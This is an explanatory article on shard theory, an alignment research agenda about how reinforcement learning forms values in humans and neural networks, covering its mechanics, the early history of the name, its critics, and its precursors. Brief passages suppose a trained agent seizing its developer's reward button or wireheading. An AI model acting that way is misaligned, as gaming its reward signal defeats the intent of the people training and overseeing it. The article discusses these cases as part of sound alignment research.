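# Shard theory as a named alignment agenda and how its claims were received

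## What does shard theory claim?

Shard theory is an account of how learners trained on reward, both humans and artificial neural networks, come to have values. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and several collaborators published it in 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing the risks of advanced AI. Their central claim is that reward builds up many partial dispositions in a learner, which they call shards, each active only in certain circumstances, and that it is usually a mistake to describe the result as one overall goal. The name also refers to an approach to AI safety based on the hope that developers who understood how rewards produce shards could choose rewards that produce good ones.

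### Alignment, reward and the agent with one goal

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard partly because nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. Developers choose a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and run a training procedure that changes those numbers until the outputs look right. The resulting system performs well in training, but developers have to guess what it will do elsewhere.

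Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training procedure of this kind. The learner takes an action in a situation and receives a number, the reward. Training then makes behaviour that led to reward more likely in similar situations. The learner's mapping from situations to actions is its policy. Suppose a developer rewards a robot each time a piece of rubbish lands in the bin, and after enough training the robot fills the bin reliably. It would do this if it pursued clean floors, but also if it pursued the reward signal and would seize the developer's reward button if it could, so the training record alone does not show which goal it has.

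Much earlier writing about advanced AI started instead with a finished agent and its goal. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom shaped much of this work. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that agents with very different final goals would still share many intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Together, these theses make a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal look dangerous, so the safety problem becomes finding a goal that is safe to maximize.

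On the forums, the pure form of this agent became known as a "wrapper mind". *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes it as an agent whose utility function no feedback can change, and whose planning machinery is so separate from its goal that any planner could be combined with any utility function. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes total reward with unlimited computing power.

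Shard theory is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Pope and Turner dispute that training tends to produce the kind of agent the thesis describes, and that humans, the only available example of a general intelligence that learned its values, are even approximately that kind of agent.

### What one reward does to a network

The argument rests on what a reward mechanically does. Turner worked it out for policy gradient methods, a family of RL methods that adjust a policy's parameters in proportion to the reward its sampled actions received. In its simplest form the rule is:

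change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

or, in symbols, Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s). Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the learning rate (a constant that the developer sets), R for the reward, and πθ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this probability rises fastest.

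For example, a learner might have two possible actions, left and right, and one parameter for each, which acts as that action's score. The probability of an action is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of both exponentials. Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The learner happens to go left and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left score and −0.5 for the right score. With a learning rate of 0.5, the scores move to 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of going left rises to about 0.62. A second rewarded move to the left raises it to about 0.71.

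The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. If it had been 0, the network would not have changed. If the right-hand action had been worth 10, the update would have been the same, since the learner never tried it. The rule makes the action that the learner took more likely, but it does not write into the network any representation of reward or any tendency to seek it. Pope, in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), called reward "the chisel that shapes those values", and Turner's slogan for the point is "reward is not the optimization target". Neither denies that a learner could come to seek reward for its own sake, which could happen if thoughts about reward were regularly among the thoughts that preceded reward.

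Shard theory depends on two complications found in real networks. First, a large network uses the same parameters in many situations, so a change made in one situation carries over to others that the network processes similarly. Second, reward often arrives after a long run of actions, and the basic rule then strengthens all of them, whether or not they helped. The process that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens is called credit assignment, and it can be very crude.

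It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond this family of methods. Leon Lang, who was on a training programme for alignment researchers when he wrote *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), agrees with the argument for plain policy gradients. But he also observes that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, seems to search at run time for actions with a high predicted value, which is much closer to the older picture.

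### The baby and the juice pouch

In September 2022, Pope and Turner applied this mechanism to people in their post *The shard theory of human values*. They make three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex is largely randomly initialized at birth, so the genome does not wire in circuits for particular concepts such as juice or friendship. Second, the brain does self-supervised learning, predicting its incoming signals and correcting itself when a prediction fails. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning, in which hard-wired circuits outside the cortex react to simple things like sugar on the tongue and strengthen whatever led to them. The theory depends most on the first assumption, which critics have attacked with evidence that many human values are partly heritable.

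David Udell, a member of the research group that formed around the theory, explains in *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) why it needs both kinds of learning. He argues that reward comes too rarely to train a random network to much competence in a complicated world, whereas prediction errors come constantly. His example is a person who guesses what lies at the edge of the visual field before turning to look. By making such guesses, the learner builds a world model, an internal model of how its surroundings work. The reward circuits respond to crude sensory patterns and have no access to this model or to the concepts that the cortex will later form.

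When a baby waves its arms about and some juice reaches its tongue, the sugar sets off the reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens whatever the cortex was doing shortly before. Udell suggests that a primitive brain could manage a rule such as strengthening the computations of the last thirty seconds, minus those already running before that. The baby does not yet have anything that should be called a desire for juice, only something like a reflex to reach for a juice pouch when one is in the middle of its visual field.

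Reflexes then chain together. In Udell's example, a baby cries at random, an adult brings a lollipop close, the sight of it triggers the baby's reaching reflex, and the reward that follows strengthens both the crying and the reaching. At each step, the baby acts in ways that lead to sugar in a wider range of situations. Because the credit rule is so imprecise, it also strengthens many useless twitches, but Udell expects these to become little more than tics because they don't regularly lead to reward.

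Meanwhile, the baby has been learning a world model through prediction, with rooms, people, and objects that still exist when out of sight. A heuristic tied to this model's concept of juice works even when the pouch is behind the sofa or in the next room, so it leads to reward more often than one tied to a particular image, and is reinforced more. A later explainer, *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), lists the progression as grabbing at the pouch, moving around to find it, and modelling where it might be. By the last stage, the baby's behaviour depends on where it thinks the juice is, and the theory describes it as caring about juice rather than the taste of juice or the reward.

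Pope and Turner describe the juice-related computations as "bidding" for plans once the child can plan. The word is a metaphor. When active, the juice-shard pushes the child's thinking in ways that have made juice-getting plans more likely to go through in the past. It might bring the memory of a pouch to mind, for example, but there is no reason to expect this unless doing so has led to juice before and reinforcement has strengthened the habit. Other shards push at the same time, which is why a baby may turn back and forth between an interesting adult and a bottle. Lang adds that constantly changing plans makes every shard's characteristic outcome less likely, so reinforcement should make plans more consistent as the child grows.

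This account differs most clearly from reward maximization in the case of wireheading, the direct stimulation of one's own reward circuit. Suppose the child, now older, learns of a device that does this at the press of a button. A reward maximizer would use it at once. The juice-shard, however, responds to how much juice the world model predicts, and the plan "press the button" contains none, so the shard bids against it. Another reason to refuse is that the child can foresee that pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, leaving less time for getting juice, seeing friends, or doing anything else the child currently cares about. Udell makes the same point about heroin, which most people avoid precisely because they know roughly how strongly it would act on their reward circuitry.

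The argument requires the learner to have other values and be able to foresee the consequences before it first presses the button. Otherwise, pressing the button would be reinforced like any other rewarded act. Turner accepts this, and proposes keeping the button out of an AI system's reach until the system can model what pressing it does. Lang is less comfortable. He thinks a system that gets large bonuses for exploring, and that comes to understand its own training, might plausibly try the button out of something like curiosity, though he grants that this would require many conditions to hold.

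### What counts as a shard

Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A computation here is something a brain or network does, and it need not occupy one place. It is contextually activated if it runs only when the situation resembles, in relevant ways, the situations in which reward strengthened it. The situation may be internal. On AXRP, Pope gives the example of a shard that becomes active when a person is thinking rudely and pushes their thoughts back towards politeness. "Downstream" means the computation exists because of past reinforcement. Computations that grew out of similar reinforcement events belong to the same shard, so everything that grew out of juice rewards belongs to the juice-shard.

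A subshard is one of the component computations, for instance the one that reaches for a pouch in plain view. Udell, writing a few weeks before Pope and Turner's post, counted any contextually activated computation that steers behaviour as a shard, called the simplest ones subshards, and took a typical shard to be a long chain of them. He defined shards by what they do, while Pope and Turner defined them by where they came from. Lang combined the two criteria by requiring that the computations were once useful for steering towards reward, which excludes accidental twitches. The three definitions overlap for the juice example but would not always identify the same shards in a trained network.

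"Shard" is also a broader word than "value". Few people would list doughnuts among their values, so Pope and Turner refer to a doughnut shard.

Shard theory resembles the older idea of the mind as a group of subagents, each with its own aims. Subagents are usually described as small rational agents that plan for their goals, and evolution may have built some of them in. A shard does not plan by default. It influences behavior in ways learned through reinforcement, can be as simple as a reflex, and may lie inactive for months. But Udell expects large shards in an adult to become clever enough to work against one another. He describes a student who turns down the best law school on offer because it would feed an egotistical streak that the student dislikes. In his explanation, the student's other shards avoid a place where the egotistical shard would get a great deal of reinforcement, while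 they still have the power to do so. Shards this sophisticated seem to differ from subagents only in their history.

The contrast with utility functions is sharper, at least as Pope draws it. Daniel Filan, interviewing him on AXRP, mentioned people who do not want Oreos near them because they know they would then want to eat them. Pope explained that someone with fixed utilities for eating Oreos and for being fit would balance the two once and gain nothing by hiding the packet. But if one shard is active when the person thinks about their health and another when an Oreo is in view, hiding the packet makes sense, because the first shard then keeps the second from becoming active. Filan also objected that he is a vegan, and that an abstract principle does govern what he orders with the menu in front of him. Pope replied that this was unusual, and that people may learn a preference for symmetry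 in their moral beliefs, which then extends to animals. The reply can account for Filan's case, though it is hard to believe that anyone would have predicted the case from the theory.

Proponents disagree on how deep this contrast goes. Udell holds that shards are what a utility function looks like in a trained agent of limited size. On this view, a full ranking of possible worlds would never fit in a brain, so the brain keeps a few rough terms of it, and if those terms negotiated perfectly, the result would look like maximization. Pope said on AXRP that he used to think something similar, that shards would make every mutually beneficial trade. He had since come to think this computationally hopeless, because it would require predicting every future context in which each shard might be active and weighing them all correctly.

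Filan objected that people also learn to assess their own thoughts, and that an internal score for thoughts looks a lot like a utility function. Pope compared this self-assessment to a classifier that researchers had trained on only 200 examples to recognize positive sentiment inside a language model. The classifier can steer what the model writes, but the highest-scoring sentence would probably be nonsense. He thinks human self-assessment likewise shapes behaviour, and that nobody would want to see it maximized. He also pointed out that some neural networks have an "energy function" whose minimum gives exactly the network's output. Such a network does optimize something in a strict sense, but the function is no easier to read than the network's parameters and reveals nothing about preferences.

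Turner has sketched a late stage of training in which shards model each other well enough to reach a lasting bargain, after which the system behaves as a coherent maximizer. This leaves open whether shard theory describes mature agents or only a phase in their development. Participants in the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026) were still unsure, and one asked whether the theory is supposed to hold after the more goal-directed shards have taken over.

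### Near and distant strangers

Pope and Turner also offer the theory as an explanation of everyday behaviour, including altruism. Most people would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, but far fewer will make the same effort for a child in equal danger on another continent. This would be odd if people simply placed a fixed value on children's lives, and one would have to add distance to the utility function by hand to account for it.

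Shard theory traces values to past rewards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile sets off the reward circuit, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up or tell a joke, and over time a friendship-shard forms. Concern for children would grow in the same way, from many occasions when someone helped or comforted a child and saw the child cheer up. Because nearly all of those occasions were face to face, the resulting shard is most active when a child is visibly present, less active when the person only knows that a particular child exists, and less active still at the news that people somewhere are suffering.

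This explanation follows from the mechanism without extra assumptions, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism. An evolutionary psychologist would expect the same pattern, because our ancestors could only help people close by. To separate the two explanations, one would need to study people with unusual histories of reward, such as those who grew up with most of their warm contact at a distance, and see whether they care more about distant strangers.

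### What the account leaves open

Bidding is the least worked-out part of the theory. Lang describes one precise version, for a network that chooses among actions. Each active shard adds to the scores of the actions it favours, and the network turns the totals into probabilities as in the left-and-right example. If the juice-shard adds 2 to the score for reaching towards the pouch, and a toy-shard adds 1 to the score for reaching towards a toy, the baby goes for the juice with probability 0.73. If the pouch is covered, the juice-shard stays inactive and the probability drops to 0.27.

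But this model covers bids for single actions, while the juice story depends on bids for plans, which have no corresponding formula. Pope and Turner do not specify how much weight each shard has, how a bid against a plan offsets a bid for it, or whether one strong shard can block what several weaker ones favour. They also leave the planner unspecified. Something has to come up with candidate plans and something has to choose among them, and shards presumably affect both. When Filan asked whether the same shard can do both jobs, Pope declined to answer, saying he would be "overstepping my epistemic grounding".

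There is also no procedure for finding a shard in a given network. The definition groups computations by the past rewards that shaped them, but it doesn't specify which pieces of the network count as separate computations or which rewards count as similar. A trained network may not have such pieces at all. Each reward might shift nearly all the parameters a little, leaving one interlocking circuit that nobody could usefully divide. Or the specialized parts might only handle perception, with the network working out what kind of situation it is in and then producing a single response, so that there are never competing bids. Only work on the internals of networks trained by RL could decide between these possibilities, and there was very little of it in 2022.

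## How was shard theory introduced, and what did the name refer to?

In July 2022, before the name appeared, Turner and Pope posted three essays that contained much of the reasoning behind shard theory. At least two of the three do not use the word "shard". A research group called Team Shard, an overview of the theory and a first post on using it for AI safety followed in August. The long essay on human values, which became the standard reference, came out in September. By then people were using the name for several different things.

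### From July to December 2022

The dates here come from the forum's *Shard Theory* tag page. On 7 July 2022 Turner published *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. He argued that where a learned concept ends up in the brain is not fixed in advance, so the genome cannot wire a fear of death directly to the concept of death. A week later Turner and Pope posted *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*. They reasoned that humans are the only known general intelligences that develop human-compatible values, so anyone who wants a machine to develop such values should first find out how people do it. On 25 July Turner posted *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that its insight came out of many conversations in which Pope challenged his assumptions about alignment, and that he was not sure who had come up with it.

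Udell introduced the name to forum readers on 9 August, in a status report on Team Shard's first month. Officially, the team was a small group in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, with John Wentworth as its mentor. Its core members were Udell, Pope and Michael Einhorn. Udell joked that its influence reached far across the Berkeley alignment community, where people at social events spoke of shard theory "in hushed, mildly confused tones". One reader commented that they had read a bunch of shard theory posts and still could not tell how it differed from older ideas about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that run an optimization process of their own. The reply described the theory as a bet that the goals a system picks up in training follow a pattern, and that researchers could predict much of this pattern from a few key choices about how to train the system.

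*Shard Theory: An Overview* came out two days later and was the first post to lay out the terminology and the main claims together. Udell called shard theory a research programme on how reward schedules relate to the values a learner ends up with, and treated humans as one kind of reinforcement learner. He thought the theory would probably not work out, but that the question was relatively unexplored and the competing accounts had little support either. He also described a phenomenon the theory could not explain. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, and may recognize an error years later without any new reward or punishment. The hard-wired reward circuits should have no access to that later understanding, so it is unclear what makes the correction. Udell thought gaps like this might well falsify the theory.

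One commenter liked the overview but worried that it went too fast for newcomers. On 25 August, Udell followed the overview with *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*. At that point the name referred to a team, a research programme about RL agents in general, and a plan for making AI safe, but nobody had yet published the full account of human values.

Pope and Turner set out shard theory on 4 September in *The shard theory of human values*. They acknowledged that the name had already been going around in drafts, comments and a private chat group on Discord before any canonical definition existed. Turner followed on 9 September with a post about value drift, meaning unwanted change in an agent's values over time. On 6 October he addressed alignment directly, sketching how one might train an AI to care reliably about diamonds, a much simpler goal than human values. Nate Soares, the head of the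 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected to the diamond plan on 13 October. A week later the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the heritability of human values counts against the theory.

Turner's last major post in the series, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, appeared on 2 December. It argued against a common way of dividing up the alignment problem, in which developers first find an objective that captures what they want (outer alignment) and then get the system to pursue it (inner alignment).

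The *Shard Theory* sequence (the forum's term for an ordered series) has twelve posts and is listed under the names of Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith. It includes seven of the posts above, all by Turner alone or with Pope. It does not include Udell's overview, so a newcomer who started with the sequence would have missed the first text that explained the vocabulary.

### Three uses of one name

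Turner has said he suggested the name to Pope when he realized that human values are influences on decisions that switch on in certain contexts. He took the word from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who had written of a "shard of desire" in an essay on the many separate drives that evolution left in people. Turner also liked the comparison with crystals, which have facets, grow, and can break off from something bigger. At the time, he guessed that the bigger thing was the utility function that a person's shards would eventually agree on.

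In the September essay, Pope and Turner distinguished three things that people meant by "shard theory":

- The shard theory of human values is the account of how reward and prediction turn a baby's reflexes into an adult's values.
- The shard theory of AI alignment, which they also call a paradigm or a frame, studies how values will form in networks trained by deep learning and what those values will be like.
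- Some people also used the name for conclusions that came out of either line of thought, such as the point that reward is not the optimization target. Pope and Turner disliked this use and preferred to say "insights from shard theory".

Different evidence bears on each of these, so it matters which one someone means. A twin study of political attitudes is relevant to the theory of human values, but it tells us little about a neural network that starts from random parameters. An experiment on a maze-solving network is relevant to how trained networks work, but it tells us little about human values. The point about reward could be correct even if neither brains nor networks contain anything worth calling a shard.

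In *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (16 November 2022), Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute think tank, took this distinction to mean that shard theory proper contained nothing about AI alignment. He warned that this would confuse people. Turner replied that he had not meant that, and that insights about alignment belonged to the AI theory but not to the theory of human values.

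Anthis then asked which of the two "shard theory" meant on its own. Turner answered that its meaning was "contextual (unfortunately)". If he told colleagues that he was working on shard theory today, they would take him to mean the AI theory. "The shard theory posts" referred to both, and "shard theory predicts that humans do X" referred to the theory of human values. He added that he still found his clarification somewhat ambiguous.

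Introductions for a wider audience differed in the same way. In October 2022 CHAI announced the work as a theory of what human values are and how they form in the brain. When Daniel Filan introduced Pope on AXRP in June 2023, he called shard theory a perspective on AI alignment that looks at what AI training has in common with human learning. The forum's wiki entry, by Udell, Noosphere89 and others, defines it as "an alignment research program" about RL agents, and describes the account of human values as something the programme might lead to. Someone who knew only CHAI's version might reasonably have thought that Miller's evidence on heritability, if correct, would refute shard theory, while someone who knew only the wiki's might have thought it was a side issue.

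### Anthis and the word "theory"

Anthis wrote his post because he had read several of the essays and found the details interesting but still could not see the big picture. He was used to "theory" meaning a generalization that data could prove wrong, stated near the beginning of a scientific paper in a sentence, a list or an equation, and he could not find one in the essays.

He proposed that the name covered four things in sequence. The first was a hunch that alignment researchers could learn something from the brain, which he traced to Turner's PhD retrospective and a comment Turner had left on someone else's post. The hunch led to a two-part question of how the human brain ensures alignment with its values and how developers could use the answer to align an AI with theirs. The shard theory of human values was a gradual attempt to answer the first part. Insights that developers could build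 into AI systems would, with luck, answer the second. On this reading, the three assumptions about the brain in the September essay belong to the theory, and the July arguments about reward and the genome are insights.

One commenter objected that the question wrongly assumes a person's values are aligned with each other. The commenter argued that these values often contradict each other and only look coherent because people rationalize, giving the examples of people with addictions taking drugs they do not want to take and of writing the comment instead of earning money. Anthis answered that alignment does not require satisfying every value, which is almost always impossible, and that brains mostly function without catastrophe. Another reply dropped the disputed word and asked how a genome, in a modern Western culture, reliably produces influences on decisions that lead people to help their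 family and friends. This is a better question because everyone agrees that people do this, whether or not their values are coherent.

Anthis's more damaging remark was that one could replace "shard" with "value" in the September essay and lose very little, and that the two July essays he had classed as insights never mention shards. He suggested that "Brain-Inspired Alignment" might be a clearer label until some central concept emerged from the research. He did not mean to dismiss the project, which he compared to the development of notations for cause and effect in statistics, such as Judea Pearl's diagrams. These were not theories of anything in particular, but they allowed researchers to state causal theories clearly enough to test them.

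Turner accepted part of this. In the first comment under the post, he wrote that he and Pope had chosen the word "shard" with care, but that calling the present version "shard theory" "may have been a mistake", partly for the reasons Anthis gave. He said they had not yet reached the stage of precise predictions, though he thought the theory already made some informal ones. In his example, an agent trained in mazes whose exit is always on the right and sometimes red might learn both to go right and to go to red things, and show either behaviour competently depending on what it saw.

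Turner made a fairly narrow concession. He regretted the word "theory", which implies more precision than the work had, but kept "shard", which Anthis thought the essays could mostly do without. He also did not rename anything.

### Chan's nine theses

A month later, on 19 December, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who posts as LawrenceC, published *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022). He wrote it for readers who already knew machine learning, because he found the existing introductions long-winded. He had discussed the theory with Turner several times but did not belong to Team Shard, and he warned that he was probably misrepresenting its views in places. His nine theses were, in plain terms:

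1. The best way to understand an agent is as a collection of shards.
2. Most shards care about concepts in the agent's world model, rather than raw sensations.
3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that past reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent will pursue.
5. Shards that pursue goals strategically will end up controlling the agent.
6. An agent's final values depend heavily on the path that training took, and only a little on the design of the network.
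7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by varying when and for what they reward it.
8. "Goal misgeneralization", in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, is not a problem for alignment.
9. Shard theory is a good model of how humans form values.

The fifth thesis extends the reasoning behind the hidden Oreo packet. A shard that others keep inactive isn't reinforced, while the others keep getting stronger. Over time, the shards that can look ahead and avoid situations that activate competing shards should be the main ones left.

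For the sixth thesis, Chan described the extreme case of a simple learner that starts with low expectations of every action and always takes the one it rates highest. Once a route yields some reward, it looks better than all the others, and in a predictable environment the learner will follow it forever. Proponents expect a milder version of this from almost all current RL methods. Their claim that network design matters little is more controversial, and Chan had a small piece of evidence against it. Researchers had trained two kinds of small network to do modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. A one-layer transformer, the design behind language models, used three to five key frequencies, whereas a plainer network with about as many parameters used up to fifty. This difference in method on a toy problem may not carry over to values, and Chan said he was quite confused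 about the question.

Most alignment researchers want a correct objective and a system that faithfully adopts it. Proponents of shard theory expect to get neither, but they think the two errors can cancel out, which is the basis of the eighth thesis. A developer who cannot write a reward function that captures what people want might still know enough about how shards form to produce good values with a flawed one. This only works if the seventh thesis is true, and Chan regarded that as fairly controversial too. Most other approaches assume that nobody can design such training without strong extra help, such as tools for reading a network's internals.

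Chan sympathized with the project and its demand for more detailed models of what happens inside agents, but he was not convinced that shards were the right level at which to describe agents. He didn't know how he would identify a shard in a neural network, or even in himself, and he wanted proponents to prioritize a working definition. He also suggested experiments that might test the theses.

He put the account of human values last on his list and treated it as optional in a sense, since shards might describe AI systems well even if the human brain comes with more of its values built in. He still thought the theory's credibility would suffer seriously if that account failed. Pope and Turner had presented their case in nearly the reverse order, starting with the human baby and turning to AI later.

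Soares, who had published his objections two months earlier, commented that summaries like this were quite valuable and offered Chan $3,000 for writing it. The prize was for the quality of the summary and was not an endorsement of the theory. Soares said he planned to offer more prizes for especially skilled summaries, at his arbitrary discretion.

### Lang and the bag of claims

Lang posted *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* on 13 January 2023. He had deliberately not read Chan's summary so that his own would be independent. He had kept wanting to answer questions like "Do I agree with shard theory?" but had decided they were confused. He proposed treating shard theory as a "bag of related claims" and judging each one separately.

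Unlike Anthis and Chan, he therefore began with all the claims that do not need the concept of a shard. He listed six and marked how far he agreed with each. He fully agreed that researchers should learn more about how humans get their values, and that the details of training determine how an RL agent behaves. He tentatively agreed that people learn most of their values during their lives. He took no side on the other three, which were that the split between inner and outer alignment makes little sense, that RL does not by default produce agents that search for whatever scores highest on some internal measure, and that advanced AI may not end up reasoning purely from consequences.

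Lang judged the claims one at a time, and so could agree with a claim's direction while rejecting its strength. Pope had tentatively guessed that human learning supplies about 60 per cent of the available evidence on how a learner's goals relate to the signal that trained it, and that several other sources, including current machine learning, together supply 36 per cent. Lang thought Pope might be right about the evidence that was public at the time, but expected that a general theory of learning and well-aimed experiments would eventually count for considerably more.

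Lang could give only a vague version of the claim about reasoning from consequences, followed by his own views, because Turner had told him that the exact claim was not yet public. Half a year after the first essays, an outsider still could not have learned all of shard theory's claims from the published posts.

Lang considered shard theory a theory of how humans form values and a frame for thinking about alignment. He thought it might become a theory of how RL agents form values but did not yet make enough concrete predictions. In support, he cited Turner's remark that calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

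Chan's and Lang's lists overlap considerably but give shards very different weight. Chan treats the existence of shards as the primary claim, while six of Lang's claims don't depend on shards. I find Lang's approach more useful for judging the later debate, because people who argued about "shard theory" were often arguing about one of those six claims, especially the one about reward.

### How widely people read it

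LessWrong gives each post a karma score, which adds up readers' votes and gives more weight to those of established users. The site also tracks links between posts, and in December 2023 a user compiled these in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* (2023). In an annual review, users vote on the lasting worth of posts at least a year old. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 333 people cast 5,007 votes. Of the 5,330 posts published in 2022, 168 reached the final vote and 161 finished with a positive score. The table gives karma as of September 2025, and a dash marks a post that is not among those 161.

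| Post | Date in 2022 | Karma | Later posts linking to it, by December 2023 | Place in the 2022 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is not the optimization target | 25 July | 355 | 62 | 5th |
| The shard theory of human values | 4 September | 235 | 42 | 49th |
| Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment | 14 July | 196 | 19 | 44th |
| Shard Theory: An Overview | 11 August | 160 | 28 | – |
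| Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems | 2 December | 138 | 17 | 13th |
| Contra shard theory (Soares) | 13 October | 101 | 6 | 117th |
| Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome | 7 July | 93 | 14 | 146th |
| A shot at the diamond-alignment problem | 6 October | 92 | 23 | – |

These are high numbers for a new research programme. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* ranks posts by the combined karma of the posts that link to them, and its top hundred for 2022 includes eight by Udell, Pope and Turner. The highest, the essay on reward, is sixth. For comparison, the post in first place, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, had 158 links. Four of the theory's posts finished in the review's top fifty, which the site features on a separate page, though the September essay only narrowly made it.

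Shard theory also drew outside attention early. Eighteen days after Udell published *Shard Theory: An Overview*, a widely read survey of who was doing what in technical alignment linked to it, and new posts were still linking to it in March 2026.

But links and karma don't measure agreement. Miller linked to Udell's overview to attack the theory, and his critique drew 59 comments, nearly as many as the September essay's 66, but only about a third as much karma. The numbers also don't measure how many people outside these forums had heard of the idea.

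The review vote is more informative, because voters were judging whether a post had held up. They ranked the essay on reward 5th and the essay on inner and outer alignment 13th. Lang classed the main claims of both as ones that can be stated without shards. The essay that defined the theory ranked 49th. By this measure, the forum's readers valued the arguments made under the name "shard theory" considerably more than the account of shards itself.

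## How much of shard theory was new?

Most parts of shard theory existed before 2022, and its proponents named some of their sources. CHAI described the work as starting from reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and learns from its errors. Udell wrote in *Shard Theory: An Overview* that one could think of shard theory as "simply applying the modern ML lens" to the question of how agents learn values. Critics disagreed about how much Pope and Turner had added to the ideas they borrowed or unknowingly repeated.

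The harshest criticism of shard theory's originality came in a comment on the September essay during LessWrong's 2022 review. The reviewer was most likely Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who had published a similar picture of the mind in 2018. The reviewer thought most of the essay's claims were true or nearly so, but that almost none of the true ones were original, since most had already appeared in writing on predictive processing and on the mind as a group of agents. The reviewer found the new claims "usually somewhat confused".

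### Minds made of parts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent alone. In one example, a child playing with blocks has an agent for building towers, which relies on smaller agents for finding, grasping and placing a block. The tower-building agent competes with an agent for knocking towers down, and both compete with hunger and sleepiness. The juice-shard, with its subshards for reaching and turning around, has much the same structure.

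Minsky mainly wanted to explain how intelligence could come from unintelligent parts. Unlike Pope and Turner, he did not trace each part to a history of reward. One of shard theory's developers also moved away from the idea of separate modules. In a comment written while the work was still under way, the developer compared the inside of a trained system to an ecosystem, with a continuous range of possible components instead of a finite list. Even a three-layer network that people would normally call one agent could be divided up differently. This view departs from Minsky's, but it also makes it harder to say what counts as a shard.

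Kaj Sotala's LessWrong posts on subagents are closer still. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) describes subagents that send competing bids to a selection mechanism, which picks a winner partly through reinforcement learning and partly based on which subagents have predicted successfully in the past. Some subagents pursue goals, while others are "habitual" and mostly carry out strategies learned through reinforcement.

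In a later post he explained how learned rules about what enters consciousness could look like planning. If a person's anger often causes harm, any rule that happens to block the anger, perhaps by producing a feeling of confusion, will tend to earn reward. Eventually the person seems to have a "confusion" subagent that wants to keep the anger down, although nothing planned this.

Chan had not reviewed Sotala's posts when he wrote his summary of the nine theses. He contrasted subagents with shards, which may lie inactive and by default do no planning. Sotala commented that his subagents could be inactive too, and that his account of bidding was close to the one Chan described. Chan agreed that the two accounts had a lot in common and apologized for the omission. He had based his idea of subagents on formal models from AI safety and on a post by John Wentworth.

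Chan still found "habitual subagent" an odd phrase, since "agent" implies having goals, and said he would have placed Sotala's work closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had in mind. Sotala replied that he had drifted towards words like "subsystems" and "parts" for that reason, and might have renamed the series if he had thought of something better. So shards do differ from subagents if a subagent is a small rational planner, but they differ much less from subagents as Sotala described them. Chan was not a member of Team Shard, so this exchange does not show whether Pope and Turner knew Sotala's posts.

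Readers also recognized bidding from other fields. A commenter on the September essay quoted a passage about the lamprey, a jawless fish, from *The Hungry Brain* by the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet. Separate regions of the lamprey's brain handle separate behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing from a predator. Each region sends a bid to a structure called the striatum, and the strength of the bid depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. The striatum and the structures around it suppress every behaviour by default and release only the one with the strongest bid. The commenter found the resemblance to shard theory shocking and took it as evidence that the theory was broadly correct.

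Another commenter pointed to a 1999 paper by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh on "options" in reinforcement learning. An option is a small policy that chains basic actions together. Higher-level controllers can switch it on or off, and reinforcement can improve it.

The lamprey's regions are mostly products of evolution and bid for actions, whereas Pope and Turner's shards are learned and bid for plans. But the earlier lamprey account was more developed in one respect, because it includes a definite rule for which region wins, and the September essay has no such rule for plans.

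The reviewer probably had Kulveit's own earlier version in mind. His *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, dated 12 December 2018 on the forum's *Human Values* tag page, combined predictive processing with the idea of sub-personalities, familiar from psychotherapy, which interact somewhat like players in a game. Kulveit also thought his proposal was original because he had found nothing like it on Google Scholar, though he took its components from elsewhere. By that standard, a new combination of existing ideas counts as new, and shard theory deserves at least as much credit.

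He explained the model further in exchanges now collected in *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*. Evolution builds some fixed predictions into the brain, which might include that the body is warm and fed, and the brain acts to make them true. An observer could describe each prediction as an agent that picks out certain features of the learned world model and raises an error when they don't match the prediction. Kulveit's sub-agents and Pope and Turner's shards both act on a learned world model, but evolution supplies the core of a sub-agent, while reinforcement builds nearly all of a shard.

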